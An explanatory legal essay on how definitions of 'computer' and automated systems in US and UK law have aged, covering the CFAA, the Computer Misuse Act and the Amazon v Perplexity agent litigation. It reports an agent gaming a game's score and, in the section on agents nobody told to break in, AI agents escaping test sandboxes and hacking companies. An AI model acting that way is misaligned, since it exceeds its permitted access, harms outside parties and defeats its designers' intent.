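# How legal definitions of computers, programs and automated systems have aged

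## What a statutory definition does and how it can age

A statutory definition states what a word covers in a particular law, whatever the word means in ordinary speech, and so determines what the law applies to. If a statute makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, "without authorization" is the operative term, the phrase that states what people may not do, and the definition of "computer" determines which machines are protected. Since the 1960s, legislatures have written definitions of computers, computer programs, computer-generated works and automated systems, and courts have had to apply them to machines the drafters had never seen.

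In 2011, Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in the United States. It defined an "autonomous vehicle" as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive itself without a person actively intervening. The legislators had fully driverless cars in mind, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, recounts that commentators soon noticed the definition also covered many new cars that could briefly take over from the driver to avoid a collision. A carmaker could have argued that collision avoidance doesn't need satellite coordinates, which the definition also required. The legislature repealed the law and passed another with a more detailed definition.

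Nevada's drafters wrote what the term was "to mean". By convention, "means" closes a definition, so the term covers only what the stated words describe. "Includes" leaves it open, so the term keeps its ordinary meaning and also covers the listed items. The British Parliament used both verbs in section 1 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which regulates human embryos outside the body. There "embryo" means "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", and references to an embryo also include an egg still in the process of fertilisation. An open definition gives judges more room to deal with new developments, but leaves everyone else less certain of the law until they rule. Even a closed definition depends on undefined words. The 1990 act defines "embryo" using the word "embryo", which mattered a great deal when scientists found a new way to make one.

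### How definitions age

Drafters have a few standard ways to define a machine, and each typically goes wrong in its own way. A functional definition goes by what a thing does, such as storing or processing data. Its coverage tends to grow as ordinary objects acquire the function, until a law about a few specialised machines applies to nearly everything with a chip in it. In 2011, for example, a US appeals court held that a basic mobile phone was a computer. A technique-based definition requires a particular technical method, and its coverage tends to shrink as industry moves to another method, leaving it with little to cover. US limits on automatic telephone diallers narrowed this way after the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a dialler must use a random or sequential number generator. Other statutes divide an industry into types of business, and these categories stop making sense once one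 company operates several types at once.

A definition can also fail when everyone agrees on what it covers. Lawmakers often care about something they cannot easily measure, so they base the rule on a proxy, which is something they can measure. A threshold definition, which covers everything above a stated number, nearly always relies on a proxy. In the 1990s, US officials wanted to keep computers that could help design nuclear weapons away from certain countries. They controlled exports according to how fast a computer could calculate, but commercial machines kept exceeding the threshold.

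*The Governance Misspecification Problem* is named after this kind of failure, which it defines as a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on proxy terms or metrics. "Misspecification" is a term from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing quickly. The agent instead scored higher by circling through the same power-ups and never finishing. Researchers call the designers' goal (winning the race) the ideal specification, the objective they build in (collecting points) the design specification, and the system's actual behaviour the revealed specification. LawAI applies this scheme to law. A statute's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, the enacted regime to the design specification, and the regime as courts and agencies interpret and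 enforce it to the revealed specification.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park shows the two ways a proxy can miss its purpose. Suppose the only purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes. Then the rule is over-inclusive, because it covers vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to keep out loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. A rule can miss in either way and still be useful, and it is misspecified only when the misses defeat its purpose. Frederick Schauer, who brought the terms "over-inclusive" and "under-inclusive" to the analysis of rules, pointed out that a 55-mile-an-hour limit is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50.

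People sometimes push a rule to that point on purpose. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then turned to missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so the treaty's wording did not cover them and American early-warning systems would not detect them. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that expressly named fractional orbital missiles. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how metrics for AI systems similarly lose their accuracy under pressure to score well on them.

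A weakness of the argument is that nobody can call a rule misspecified without knowing its purpose. LawAI grants that a purpose may be "some complex weighted combination" of aims that no one can fully state. One remedy it proposes is to write the purpose into the statute, so that judges can interpret the definition in light of it. There is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.

### What courts and legislatures can do about it

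When a definition no longer fits, a court can apply the words literally, stretch them, or refuse to. A legislature can amend the definition, repeal it, or give an agency the power to set it. The British litigation over cloned embryos involved several of these responses within sixteen months.

The new technique was cell nuclear replacement, in which scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an unfertilised egg, without any fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the result therefore could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and that the 1990 act did not regulate it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, because the definition, read literally, required fertilisation. Nineteen days later Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman a human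 embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. This banned the most feared use of the technique but did not restrict research.

In January 2002 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court, and in March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed Quintavalle's further appeal in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*. Both courts held that the act covered cloned embryos, but for different reasons. The Court of Appeal admitted that it was straining the language to close a gap. The Lords, as Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* explains, made no such admission. Because the definition of "embryo" itself used the word "embryo", they took the drafter to have assumed its ordinary meaning, and emphasised "live" and "human". They read the words about fertilisation as specifying when an embryo began to count as one,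 not how it had to be created.

An agency can usually change a definition faster than a court or a legislature can. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia redesigned its products to fall outside the definition of a restricted chip. The department revised the definition in October 2023, and the change took effect less than a week after it was announced.

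### Two rules of reading

How far a court will go depends partly on which date's meaning it gives the words. American federal courts start from the ordinary meaning when the statute was enacted. In the US Supreme Court's *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), a trucking company wanted to send a driver's wage claim to arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The act exempts transport workers' "contracts of employment", and the company argued that the driver, Dominic Oliveira, had no such contract because he was an independent contractor. That argument sounds natural to a modern lawyer, but the Court found from dictionaries, judgments and statutes of around 1925 that people then used "contract of employment" for almost any agreement to perform work, and it ruled for Oliveira. It reasoned that judges who give old words new meanings risk amending legislation outside the procedure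 the Constitution lays down and upsetting the expectations of people who have relied on the settled meaning.

So the older meaning is not always the narrower one. Here it gave the exemption a wider reach than current usage would have.

A word with a fixed meaning can still come to cover new things. A year earlier, in *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States*, the same court considered whether stock options were "money remuneration" under a railroad pension tax of 1937. It held, five to four, that they were not, because "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange and people do not buy goods with stock. Justice Breyer, dissenting, worried that this reading would limit the statute to the forms of money used in the 1930s. Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that "new applications may arise in light of changes in the world", and that electronic pay transfers would count today even if few people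 had used them in 1937.

British courts presume that a statute is "always speaking". They read it in the light of changes since its enactment, including technical ones, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose tie it to a historic meaning. The UK Supreme Court has justified the rule on the practical ground that Parliament could not realistically keep most statutes up to date by constant amendment. To decide whether a new thing falls within old words, British judges use a test that Lord Wilberforce set out in 1981 and the Lords approved in the embryo case. They ask whether the new facts belong to "the same genus" as those the statute addressed, or whether the statute has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. They should be less willing to extend the words if the act was meant to be restrictive, and much less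 willing if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension". They may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done.

That test can exclude a new technology, as the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners* (2023) shows. British law set value added tax on "newspapers" at zero. News Corp, publisher of *The Times* and *The Sun*, claimed back more than £35 million in tax on its digital editions for 2010 to 2016. It had a good argument from the law's purpose. The tribunal of first instance had found that the relief existed to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, and a digital edition with much the same content serves those ends as well as a printed one. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Lords Hamblen and Burrows, for the majority, answered that this argument would cover too much, since a rolling news website serves the same purpose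 but is not a newspaper. In 1975, the date to which European law tied the relief, a newspaper was a printed object that a buyer could read without owning a device. One with colour photographs, or printed on some substitute for paper, would still have qualified. The majority held that a digital edition was different in kind because it was a service, whereas a printed newspaper was a good.

Much of this rested on European tax law, which barred member states from extending such reliefs and required courts to read them strictly. The case is therefore weak authority for refusing to update a statute that is not subject to those constraints. By the time of the judgment, Parliament had already extended the zero rate to electronic editions from May 2020.

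Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but not with the rule. He saw no reason to presume either that a statute covers new inventions or that it does not, and called novelty "an essentially neutral factor". Victorian judges had decided without a doctrine whether a bicycle was a "carriage". In 1879 they held that it was, under a law against furious driving, and in 1880 that it was not, under a law authorising road tolls. He argued that the word's meaning had not changed in either case, only the set of things to which people might apply it, and that the purpose of each law determined the answer. This comes close to Justice Gorsuch's position. Martin Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, criticises the *News Corp* judgments and finds that the "always speaking" label covers at least four different principles. He thinks it especially important to distinguish reading a statute in a modern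 light from "recasting" it, where judges strain the text so that it deals sensibly with something new. On that view, the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords may have treated the word "embryo" quite differently, although they reached the same outcome.

### The dispute over technology neutrality

Because courts can do only so much to update a definition, drafters might try to write one that is technology-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on how a technology works. Supporters say that such a law lasts longer, does not favour one method over its rivals, and stops companies from escaping it by changing their engineering. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) partly supports this confidence in general law, arguing that the belief that rapid technical change demands equally rapid legislation is "often wrong".

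Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of technology regulation, pointed out in 2006 that technological neutrality competes with legal certainty. Wording that is less tied to particular machines may last longer, but it gives people less guidance on what to do. Chris Reed, a British professor of technology law, added in 2007 that people who call for neutrality mean several different things by it, and that very general wording can leave those who must comply unsure what the law requires. Writing about surveillance statutes in 2010, the American law professor Paul Ohm objected that neutral wording extends police powers to each new technology without any debate on whether the police should have them there. He saw an advantage in statutes tied to one technology, because when people stop using it, the government has to ask the legislature for powers over whatever replaces it.

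Broad wording in American copyright law has reached further than its drafters expected. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" made primarily to break the encryption on copyrighted works. Representative Howard Coble, one of the Act's architects, said that the drafters had aimed carefully at "black boxes", physical gadgets like the descramblers that people used to watch cable channels without paying. Those boxes never appeared, and pirates shared free software instead. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to links to websites that offered it. This brought the statute into conflict with constitutional protection for speech, and the courts sided with the statute. LawAI counts this as misspecification, because Congress banned more than it intended. A copyright owner could fairly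 reply that the software did what the boxes would have done, and that a ban limited to boxes would have been useless within a few years. Ohm's objection still holds, because Congress had never debated whether to ban the publication of code.

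## A computer defined by its functions: the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its functional definition of a computer dates from 1984, when, by one measure, only 8 per cent of American households had one. In *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress, Berris (2023) traces the law partly to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war on a military computer that he mistakes for a game. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David and asked his advisers whether it could happen. The House committee that examined the bill also mentioned the film, and worried that the telephone and the personal computer together had opened "a whole new dimension of criminal activity". Congress chose to define "computer" in the law, whereas the British Parliament chose not to in its own hacking law six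 years later.

### The definition, clause by clause

Section 1030(e)(1) of title 18 of the US Code starts its definition of a computer with "an electronic, magnetic, optical, electrochemical, or other high speed data processing device". The four adjectives name physical ways of handling data, and "or other" keeps the list open, so hardware is not excluded just because it is a new kind. The definition sets no number or date for "high speed", so a court could compare a device with machines in use at the time of the case or with those of 1984, by which standard almost any modern chip is fast.

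The device must also be one "performing logical, arithmetic, or storage functions". Because of the "or", any one of these functions is enough. A computer "means" such a device, but it also "includes" "any data storage facility or communications facility" that is "directly related to or operating in conjunction with" the device. Disk drives and network equipment therefore count because they work with a processor, even if they compute nothing themselves.

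Those words covered a good deal of ordinary office equipment even in 1984. A pocket calculator, for example, is an electronic device that performs arithmetic. So the drafters ended the definition by excluding "an automated typewriter or typesetter, a portable hand held calculator, or other similar device". They presumably wanted to exclude small, single-purpose machines that no intruder could reach over a telephone line. But they listed examples without stating the principle behind them, so later courts had to work out what made another device "similar".

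Courts have split over whether a cloud account, such as an online email or file-storage account, counts as a "computer". Such an account is a right to use part of a company's servers, not a device in the ordinary sense. The servers themselves are an easier case, and Berris cites a ruling that the web servers holding a large social network's member data qualified. The disagreement about accounts still matters because it affects whose computer an intruder has entered, and so whether he needed permission from the account holder or from the company.

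### A radio system and a basic phone

In 2003 Rajib Mitra, a graduate student in Madison, Wisconsin, jammed the radio system that the city's police, fire and ambulance crews used. A computer assigned each conversation to a free channel, using control signals carried on one of the system's 20 frequencies. Mitra's transmissions drowned out those signals, and on Halloween, with large crowds in the city, the crews could not coordinate by radio.

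On appeal in *United States v. Mitra* (2005), Mitra argued that Congress had been thinking of people who break into computers, not of someone who interferes with a radio. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. It held that the chip that assigned the channels was a high-speed data processing device, and that the rest of the radio system was a communications facility operating in conjunction with it. The court also reasoned that if Congress had to exclude typewriters and calculators by name, the statute must cover other devices with processors inside. Judge Easterbrook accepted that the statute would cover more things as more of them acquired "built-in intelligence", and said that only Congress could change that.

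Six years later the Eighth Circuit applied the definition to a mobile phone, in *United States of America v. Neil Scott Kramer* (2011). Kramer had pleaded guilty to transporting a minor across state lines, intending to engage in criminal sexual activity with her. He had called and texted her for six months on a Motorola Motorazr V3. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for an offender who uses a computer to entice a minor, using the hacking statute's definition of "computer". The trial judge sentenced Kramer to 168 months because the phone counted as a computer, and acknowledged that he would otherwise have given 140.

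The government called no expert. It produced the user's manual and a printout from Motorola's website, which listed 5 megabytes of memory, a graphics accelerator and the ability to run software. Judge Wollman, writing for the court, described what the phone did when Kramer used it. The phone timed his calls, and the court thought this counting alone was enough to show that it performed logical and arithmetic operations. When he texted, it stored characters, displayed the message so far, and could predict words as he typed.

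Kramer tried unsuccessfully to narrow the definition in several ways. He wanted it to cover only devices being used to access the internet, but it does not mention networks. He also argued that an electronic device must be "high speed", while the government replied that electronic devices are fast by nature. Wollman saw no need to decide between them, because modern phones processed data at least as fast as the desktop computers of the 1980s. On the exclusion, he admitted that the statute did not explain what made a typewriter similar to a calculator, but he found "few similarities" between either of them and a modern phone. A more generous court might have read "similar" to cover any single-purpose device containing a chip, but even that reading would not clearly have excluded a phone that ran software and had a customisable menu.

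The court conceded that people might not ordinarily call such a phone a computer, and that Congress might never have expected the definition to cover one. It quoted Orin Kerr, a law professor who studies computer crime, on household items that meet the definition, including coffeemakers, microwave ovens, watches, refrigerators, alarm clocks and children's toys. The commission that writes the sentencing guidelines, however, had earlier added a term to a related guideline because it thought that "computer" missed some internet devices, such as Web-TV.

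### The second filter

A coffeemaker could meet the Act's definition of a computer without being protected by the Act, because Congress had always limited which computers it covered. The 1984 version covered only computers that held national security or financial information and those run by or for the government. The Justice Department complained that this made prosecutions difficult, and in 1986 Congress substituted the term "federal interest computer" in several offences. The term meant a computer used by the federal government or a financial institution, or one of two or more computers used in the crime that were not all in the same state. An attack on a local shop's computer from across town was left to state law.

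In 1996 Congress replaced that term with "protected computer", which still covered government and bank machines and added any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce or communication. The hacker's location no longer mattered. When Mitra pointed out that his jamming never crossed a state line, the Seventh Circuit answered that the statute protects a computer used in interstate communication wherever the harm comes from. In 2008 Congress widened the definition to computers "used in or affecting" such commerce, a phrase that usually extends a US statute as far as Congress's power over commerce goes.

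The filter depended on how people used a machine. In 1986 few machines exchanged data across state lines, but nearly all of them do now because internet connections carry interstate traffic. Courts have read "protected computer" to cover every computer connected to the internet, and Berris concludes that this includes smart appliances and fitness trackers. But election officials generally keep voting machines off the internet, and the Justice Department doubted that the existing wording covered them, so Congress added voting systems by name in 2020.

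### From the machine to the permission

Because the Act's definition of a computer covered nearly every machine, defendants had to argue about its other terms. The Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization", a phrase it does not define, or by exceeding authorized access. It defines exceeding authorized access as using authorized access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter", which still relies on the undefined idea of authorization. For years appeals courts disagreed about whether a person who broke a website's terms of service, or an employer's computer policy, had committed a federal crime.

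The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled for him, six to three. It treated authorization as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" that depends on whether a person may enter a system, or an area within it, and not on his reasons for entering. The Act's broad definition of a computer contributed to this narrow reading. Since the Act covered every computer on the internet, the government's interpretation would have made it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

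A password clearly counts as a gate, but the majority left open in a footnote whether a contract or policy might too. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that a public website has no gates, so a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn had not acted without authorization, even after LinkedIn told it to stop. Other judges have been stricter. One trial court thought a jury could find the access element met where someone guessed the addresses of pages that had no password but were obviously meant to be private.

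### Agents that act for users

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, have shifted the argument again. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots of what the browser displays to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Amazon could have blocked the Assistant if it had identified itself to websites, but Perplexity did not have it do so. Amazon sued in November 2025.

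An older Ninth Circuit case seemed to help Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the company's users had agreed to the messages. In March 2026 a trial judge similarly found that the Assistant had the customer's permission to enter the account but not Amazon's, and she granted a preliminary injunction. Perplexity appealed. According to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia, one appeal judge said that the law was "not really built" to consider AI, and another said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

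The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026 without ruling on authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) relied instead on the wording of the offence, which applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer. Citing a definition from the federal firearms chapter, he read "whoever" to mean a person, including a company, so the Assistant could not commit the offence, however advanced it was. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanged data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity saw the pages only as screenshots. Smith concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant as a tool. He added that doubts about a criminal statute should favour the defendant, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution as accomplices.

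Much of this reasoning depends on how Perplexity built its product. If an agent's browser ran on its maker's servers, those servers would send requests to Amazon directly, and the same reasoning would not apply well. Smith expressly left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself would be gaining access, and limited the ruling to the facts in the filings.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes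 that Amazon now relies on contract law, and that it invoked its conditions of use when it blocked Meta's agent Muse the same week. Smith had pointed out that Amazon could still regulate its customers through such terms.

### Agents that nobody told to break in

In the Perplexity case, at least a shopper wanted the agent to enter the store. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three companies during security tests. It had told some of the models in their prompts that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error made this untrue. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) connects these incidents to the Amazon ruling, because if only a person can access a computer, somebody has to decide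 which person did so.

There may be no person who meets the Act's requirement of intentional access. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at either company directed an agent to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, said in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to a charge under the Act as it stands. Paul Ohm, the critic of technology-neutral surveillance laws, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

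The Act has covered accidental damage before. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that spread much further than he intended and disabled parts of the early internet. He was still convicted because, as an appeals court explained in 1991, the government had to show that he intended the access, not the damage. But Morris did mean his program to enter other people's machines, so his case is a poor precedent for holding the AI companies' engineers liable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who also spoke to Johnson, has a better argument for liability. He thinks the first company this happened to could say it did not know its agents were capable of it, but that after several incidents no company can.

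A bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the reported changes concern who is responsible and what they must have known, not the meaning of "computer".

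### Whether the definition lasted

In the definition's favour, it has covered smartphones, cloud servers and home cameras without amendment, whereas a list of the computers of 1984 would have needed constant revision. In 2022, prosecutors used the Act to charge two men who had allegedly got into strangers' Ring devices. If the law's purpose is to stop intrusions, covering a camera in somebody's house is hardly over-inclusive.

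However, the absence of amendments is weaker evidence than it looks. When a definition is too narrow, defendants go free and prosecutors ask Congress to fix it, as they did after 1984. An overly broad definition mostly harms defendants, who have much less influence over legislation. The courts in *Mitra* and *Kramer* invited Congress to narrow the definition if it wished. Congress has amended the Act many times, generally to cover more conduct and more machines.

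Whether the definition's breadth does harm depends on the rule that uses it. In the hacking offences, the words "without authorization" excluded most everyday conduct, though it was not settled until 2021 that misusing a valid login was not in itself a federal crime. Other rules that use the definition do not automatically include that requirement. The sentencing guideline in Kramer's case had its own limit, applying only to people who used the computer to communicate directly with a minor or the minor's carer. A rule with no such limit can have absurd results. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the terms of a man's supervised release restricted his access to any "computer" as the Act defines it. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him that this was potentially too broad, because it could have applied to an internet-connected refrigerator, a Fitbit watch and some cars.

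## A computer left undefined: British hacking and evidence law

Britain had no law against hacking when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over the telephone network. Between October 1984 and January 1985 they logged on from home with other people's customer numbers and passwords. They read information they had no right to see, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill. Prosecutors charged them with forgery.

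The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 made it a crime to make a "false instrument" with the intention that someone would accept it as genuine and act on it to a person's loss. Its drafters tried to allow for new technology by defining an instrument to include "any disc, tape, sound track or other device" on which information is "recorded or stored", electronically or otherwise. The Act also treated a machine that responded to a false instrument like a person who accepted one.

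Even so, the prosecution struggled to say what the instrument was, and the trial judge had to ask once all its evidence was in. The Crown eventually settled on the part of Prestel's computer that held each number and password while the system checked them, and then erased them. The jury convicted, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and five judges in the House of Lords unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon took the ordinary meaning of "recorded" and "stored" to be keeping something for an appreciable time in order to retrieve it later, and Prestel had kept the passwords only for a moment. The Court of Appeal had also noticed that the prosecution was treating the same machine as both the instrument the hackers had made and the machine they had fooled.

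The prosecution failed despite the phrases "or other device" and "other means", because the statute's verbs did not fit the facts and the crime was designed around documents. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into the statute, and said that Parliament should decide whether to make hacking a crime. In November 1987, the MP Alex Carlile asked the government about rewriting the definition of "instrument" (Hansard, 1987), but Parliament created new offences instead.

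### Why Parliament left the word out

The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, published its final report on computer misuse in October 1989. It proposed new offences but advised against defining "computer". It thought a comprehensive definition would be so complex that it would cause long arguments and confuse magistrates and juries, and that the word's ordinary meaning would rarely cause problems. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Computer misuse offences*, a chapter of a criminal law textbook, note that the Commission thought it would be "foolish" to attempt a definition. The Crown Prosecution Service now gives a somewhat different reason in its legal guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, saying that any definition would soon have gone out of date.

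The American experience supports the Commission's reason for leaving "computer" undefined better than it supports the prosecutors' reason. The functional definition Congress enacted in 1984 has not gone out of date, but lawyers have argued in court over whether it covered a radio system and a basic phone.

Michael Colvin, a Conservative MP, took up the Commission's proposals in a private member's bill. He told the Commons that his 1964 dictionary did not list the noun "computer", so the ordinary meaning the bill relied on was fairly new. Harry Cohen, a Labour MP, objected that the bill did not define the word, and warned that it could come to cover washing machines, car locks, light switches and watches (Hansard, 1990). He imagined an MP who found an electronic organiser in the street, pressed a button to find out whose it was, and faced six months in prison.

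Cohen also pointed out an inconsistency in the government's position. In March 1989 a Home Office minister had refused to legislate against electronic bugging devices because any definition would be either too narrow to keep up with technology or too wide to enforce. Now the government supported a hacking law with no definition. Douglas Hogg, the minister in the debate, only cited the Law Commission's advice. Colvin answered that the bill punished only people who intended to gain unauthorised access.

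In May 1990 Cohen proposed an exemption for computers that controlled equipment "used only for personal, domestic or recreational purposes". Colvin replied, in Hansard (1990), that this could excuse someone who interfered with the navigation equipment of a small aeroplane, and Cohen withdrew the amendment. The exemption was narrower than Colvin's reply suggested, because it applied only when a person operated the same machine whose contents they wanted to reach. It would have excused a neighbour who operated someone's washing machine, but probably not a stranger who used a computer elsewhere to get into a home camera. It might also have excused someone who picked up their partner's phone and searched it.

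### How the Act works without a definition

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* became law on 29 June 1990. A person commits the basic offence in section 1 by causing "a computer to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data in any computer. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know that it is. Pressing a key to bring up the next page on somebody's screen can be enough, but reading what is already there is not, because the reader has not made the computer do anything.

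Section 17 of the Act does define "access", which includes copying data and using a program. It also says that access is unauthorised when a person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from someone who is. By contrast, the US Congress had defined the computer in detail but left the meaning of "without authorization" to the courts.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not define "computer", so British prosecutors borrow a definition from a 1997 drink-driving case, in which Lord Hoffmann described a computer as "a device for storing, processing and retrieving information". The Crown Prosecution Service infers from this that smartphones and tablets can qualify. But Hoffmann was interpreting a statute about evidence, so his description does not settle what the word means in the 1990 Act.

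Prosecutors' other source is the Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime. It defines a "computer system" as "any device or a group of interconnected or related devices", at least one of which "pursuant to a program, performs automatic processing of data". Unlike the American definition, it does not require high speed or list excluded machines. It does require a program, but that excludes hardly any modern appliance. Countries did not have to copy the definition into their own law as long as that law covered the same things, so Britain could join without adding a definition to the Act. In 2012 the committee that oversees the treaty still saw enough doubt about the wording to issue guidance that it covered smartphones and tablets.

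### Who bears the uncertainty

One objection to leaving "computer" undefined is that judges must then define it, and defendants learn the answer only at trial. Ormerod and Laird show how much room for argument this leaves. They tentatively suggest that a computer must be able to store, retrieve and process information. On their test, traffic lights that respond to the traffic are a computer, but lights that change at fixed intervals are not. An ordinary washing machine is not a computer either, because it follows instructions without processing them, though they expect courts to treat "smart" appliances as computers. Another lawyer could fairly say that any washing machine that weighs its load and adjusts the water already processes information.

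Leaving "computer" undefined has caused little trouble in practice. The All Party Parliamentary Internet Group, a committee of MPs and peers, reviewed the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in 2004. Ormerod and Laird report that the group found no difficulty with the Act's undefined words and recommended leaving them as they were. The Home Office told the group that it had "never come across a case" in which a court had failed to read "computer" broadly.

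That is only modest evidence. Courts convicted just 161 people under the Act between 1990 and 2006, so few defendants had a chance to test the word. The Home Office was also measuring success by whether courts read it widely, which suits prosecutors but doesn't address defendants' concern that courts might read it too widely.

But a definition would not necessarily have protected defendants better. The American definition would almost certainly cover Cohen's washing machine, which would settle the neighbour's doubt by making the machine a computer. Only a narrower definition, or an exemption like Cohen's, would have helped. Without either, people rely on the requirement that they knew they had no permission, and on prosecutors' judgement about which cases are worth bringing.

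Much of the real uncertainty has concerned permission, even though the Act defines it. In the 1990s two police officers had an operator search the police national computer for their private purposes, much as Nathan Van Buren misused a police database in Georgia. The High Court held that they had not committed the section 1 offence. In a later case, *Allison*, the House of Lords suggested that this was because the operator, who actually used the computer, had permission to answer police requests. The employee in *Allison* was allowed to see certain customer accounts, but she opened others and passed on details that helped criminals forge credit cards. The Lords held that her conduct fell within section 1. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, they added that employees are guilty only if the employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. Jisc, which provides internet services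 to British universities, pointed out the same weakness, that permission to use a computer may cover only some kinds of action.

### What did age

Another offence in the 1990 Act prohibited the unauthorised "modification" of a computer's contents. Its drafters had viruses and deleted files in mind. A denial-of-service attack sends a machine so much traffic that it cannot serve its users, and can do this without deleting anything.

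David Lennon, a teenager dismissed from his job, sent his former employer about five million emails. A district judge threw out the case, reasoning that the owner of a mail server consents to receiving mail. The High Court disagreed in 2006, holding that this consent does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. Fafinski (2007), in *Cyber crime*, nevertheless thought that the case "neatly illustrates" the Computer Misuse Act's failure to keep up with technology. Parliament had by then replaced the "modification" offence with a wider one covering unauthorised acts that impair a computer, but it left "computer" undefined. MacEwan (2008), in *The Computer Misuse Act 1990*, describes the change as the government's response to such attacks and to the spread of hacking tools.

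The section 1 offence has caused a longer dispute because it takes no account of good motives. A security researcher who looks for weaknesses in a system without its owner's permission, intending to warn the owner, commits the same offence as a snooper. Colvin had foreseen this complaint and answered that companies wanting such a service could authorise it. That works for a firm that hires a tester, but it is less useful to a researcher studying a flaw that affects thousands of companies, or servers owned by criminals, who will not give permission.

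Cohen proposed a public interest defence in 1990, mainly for journalists and whistleblowers. Colvin rejected it as "general and vague", and Cohen predicted that Parliament might have to return to the matter. Security firms began campaigning for a defence in 2020. Simon Whittaker, a consultant in Belfast, said police came to his door after wrongly connecting his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack. Prosecutors have published factors for deciding whether a charge is in the public interest, but the CyberUp Campaign argues in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* that this is not enough.

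Ministers moved slowly. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a proposed defence because criminals might exploit it. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, committed the government to reform. But in the Home Office's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in February, he would not say whether a defence would cover people who gather intelligence on threats.

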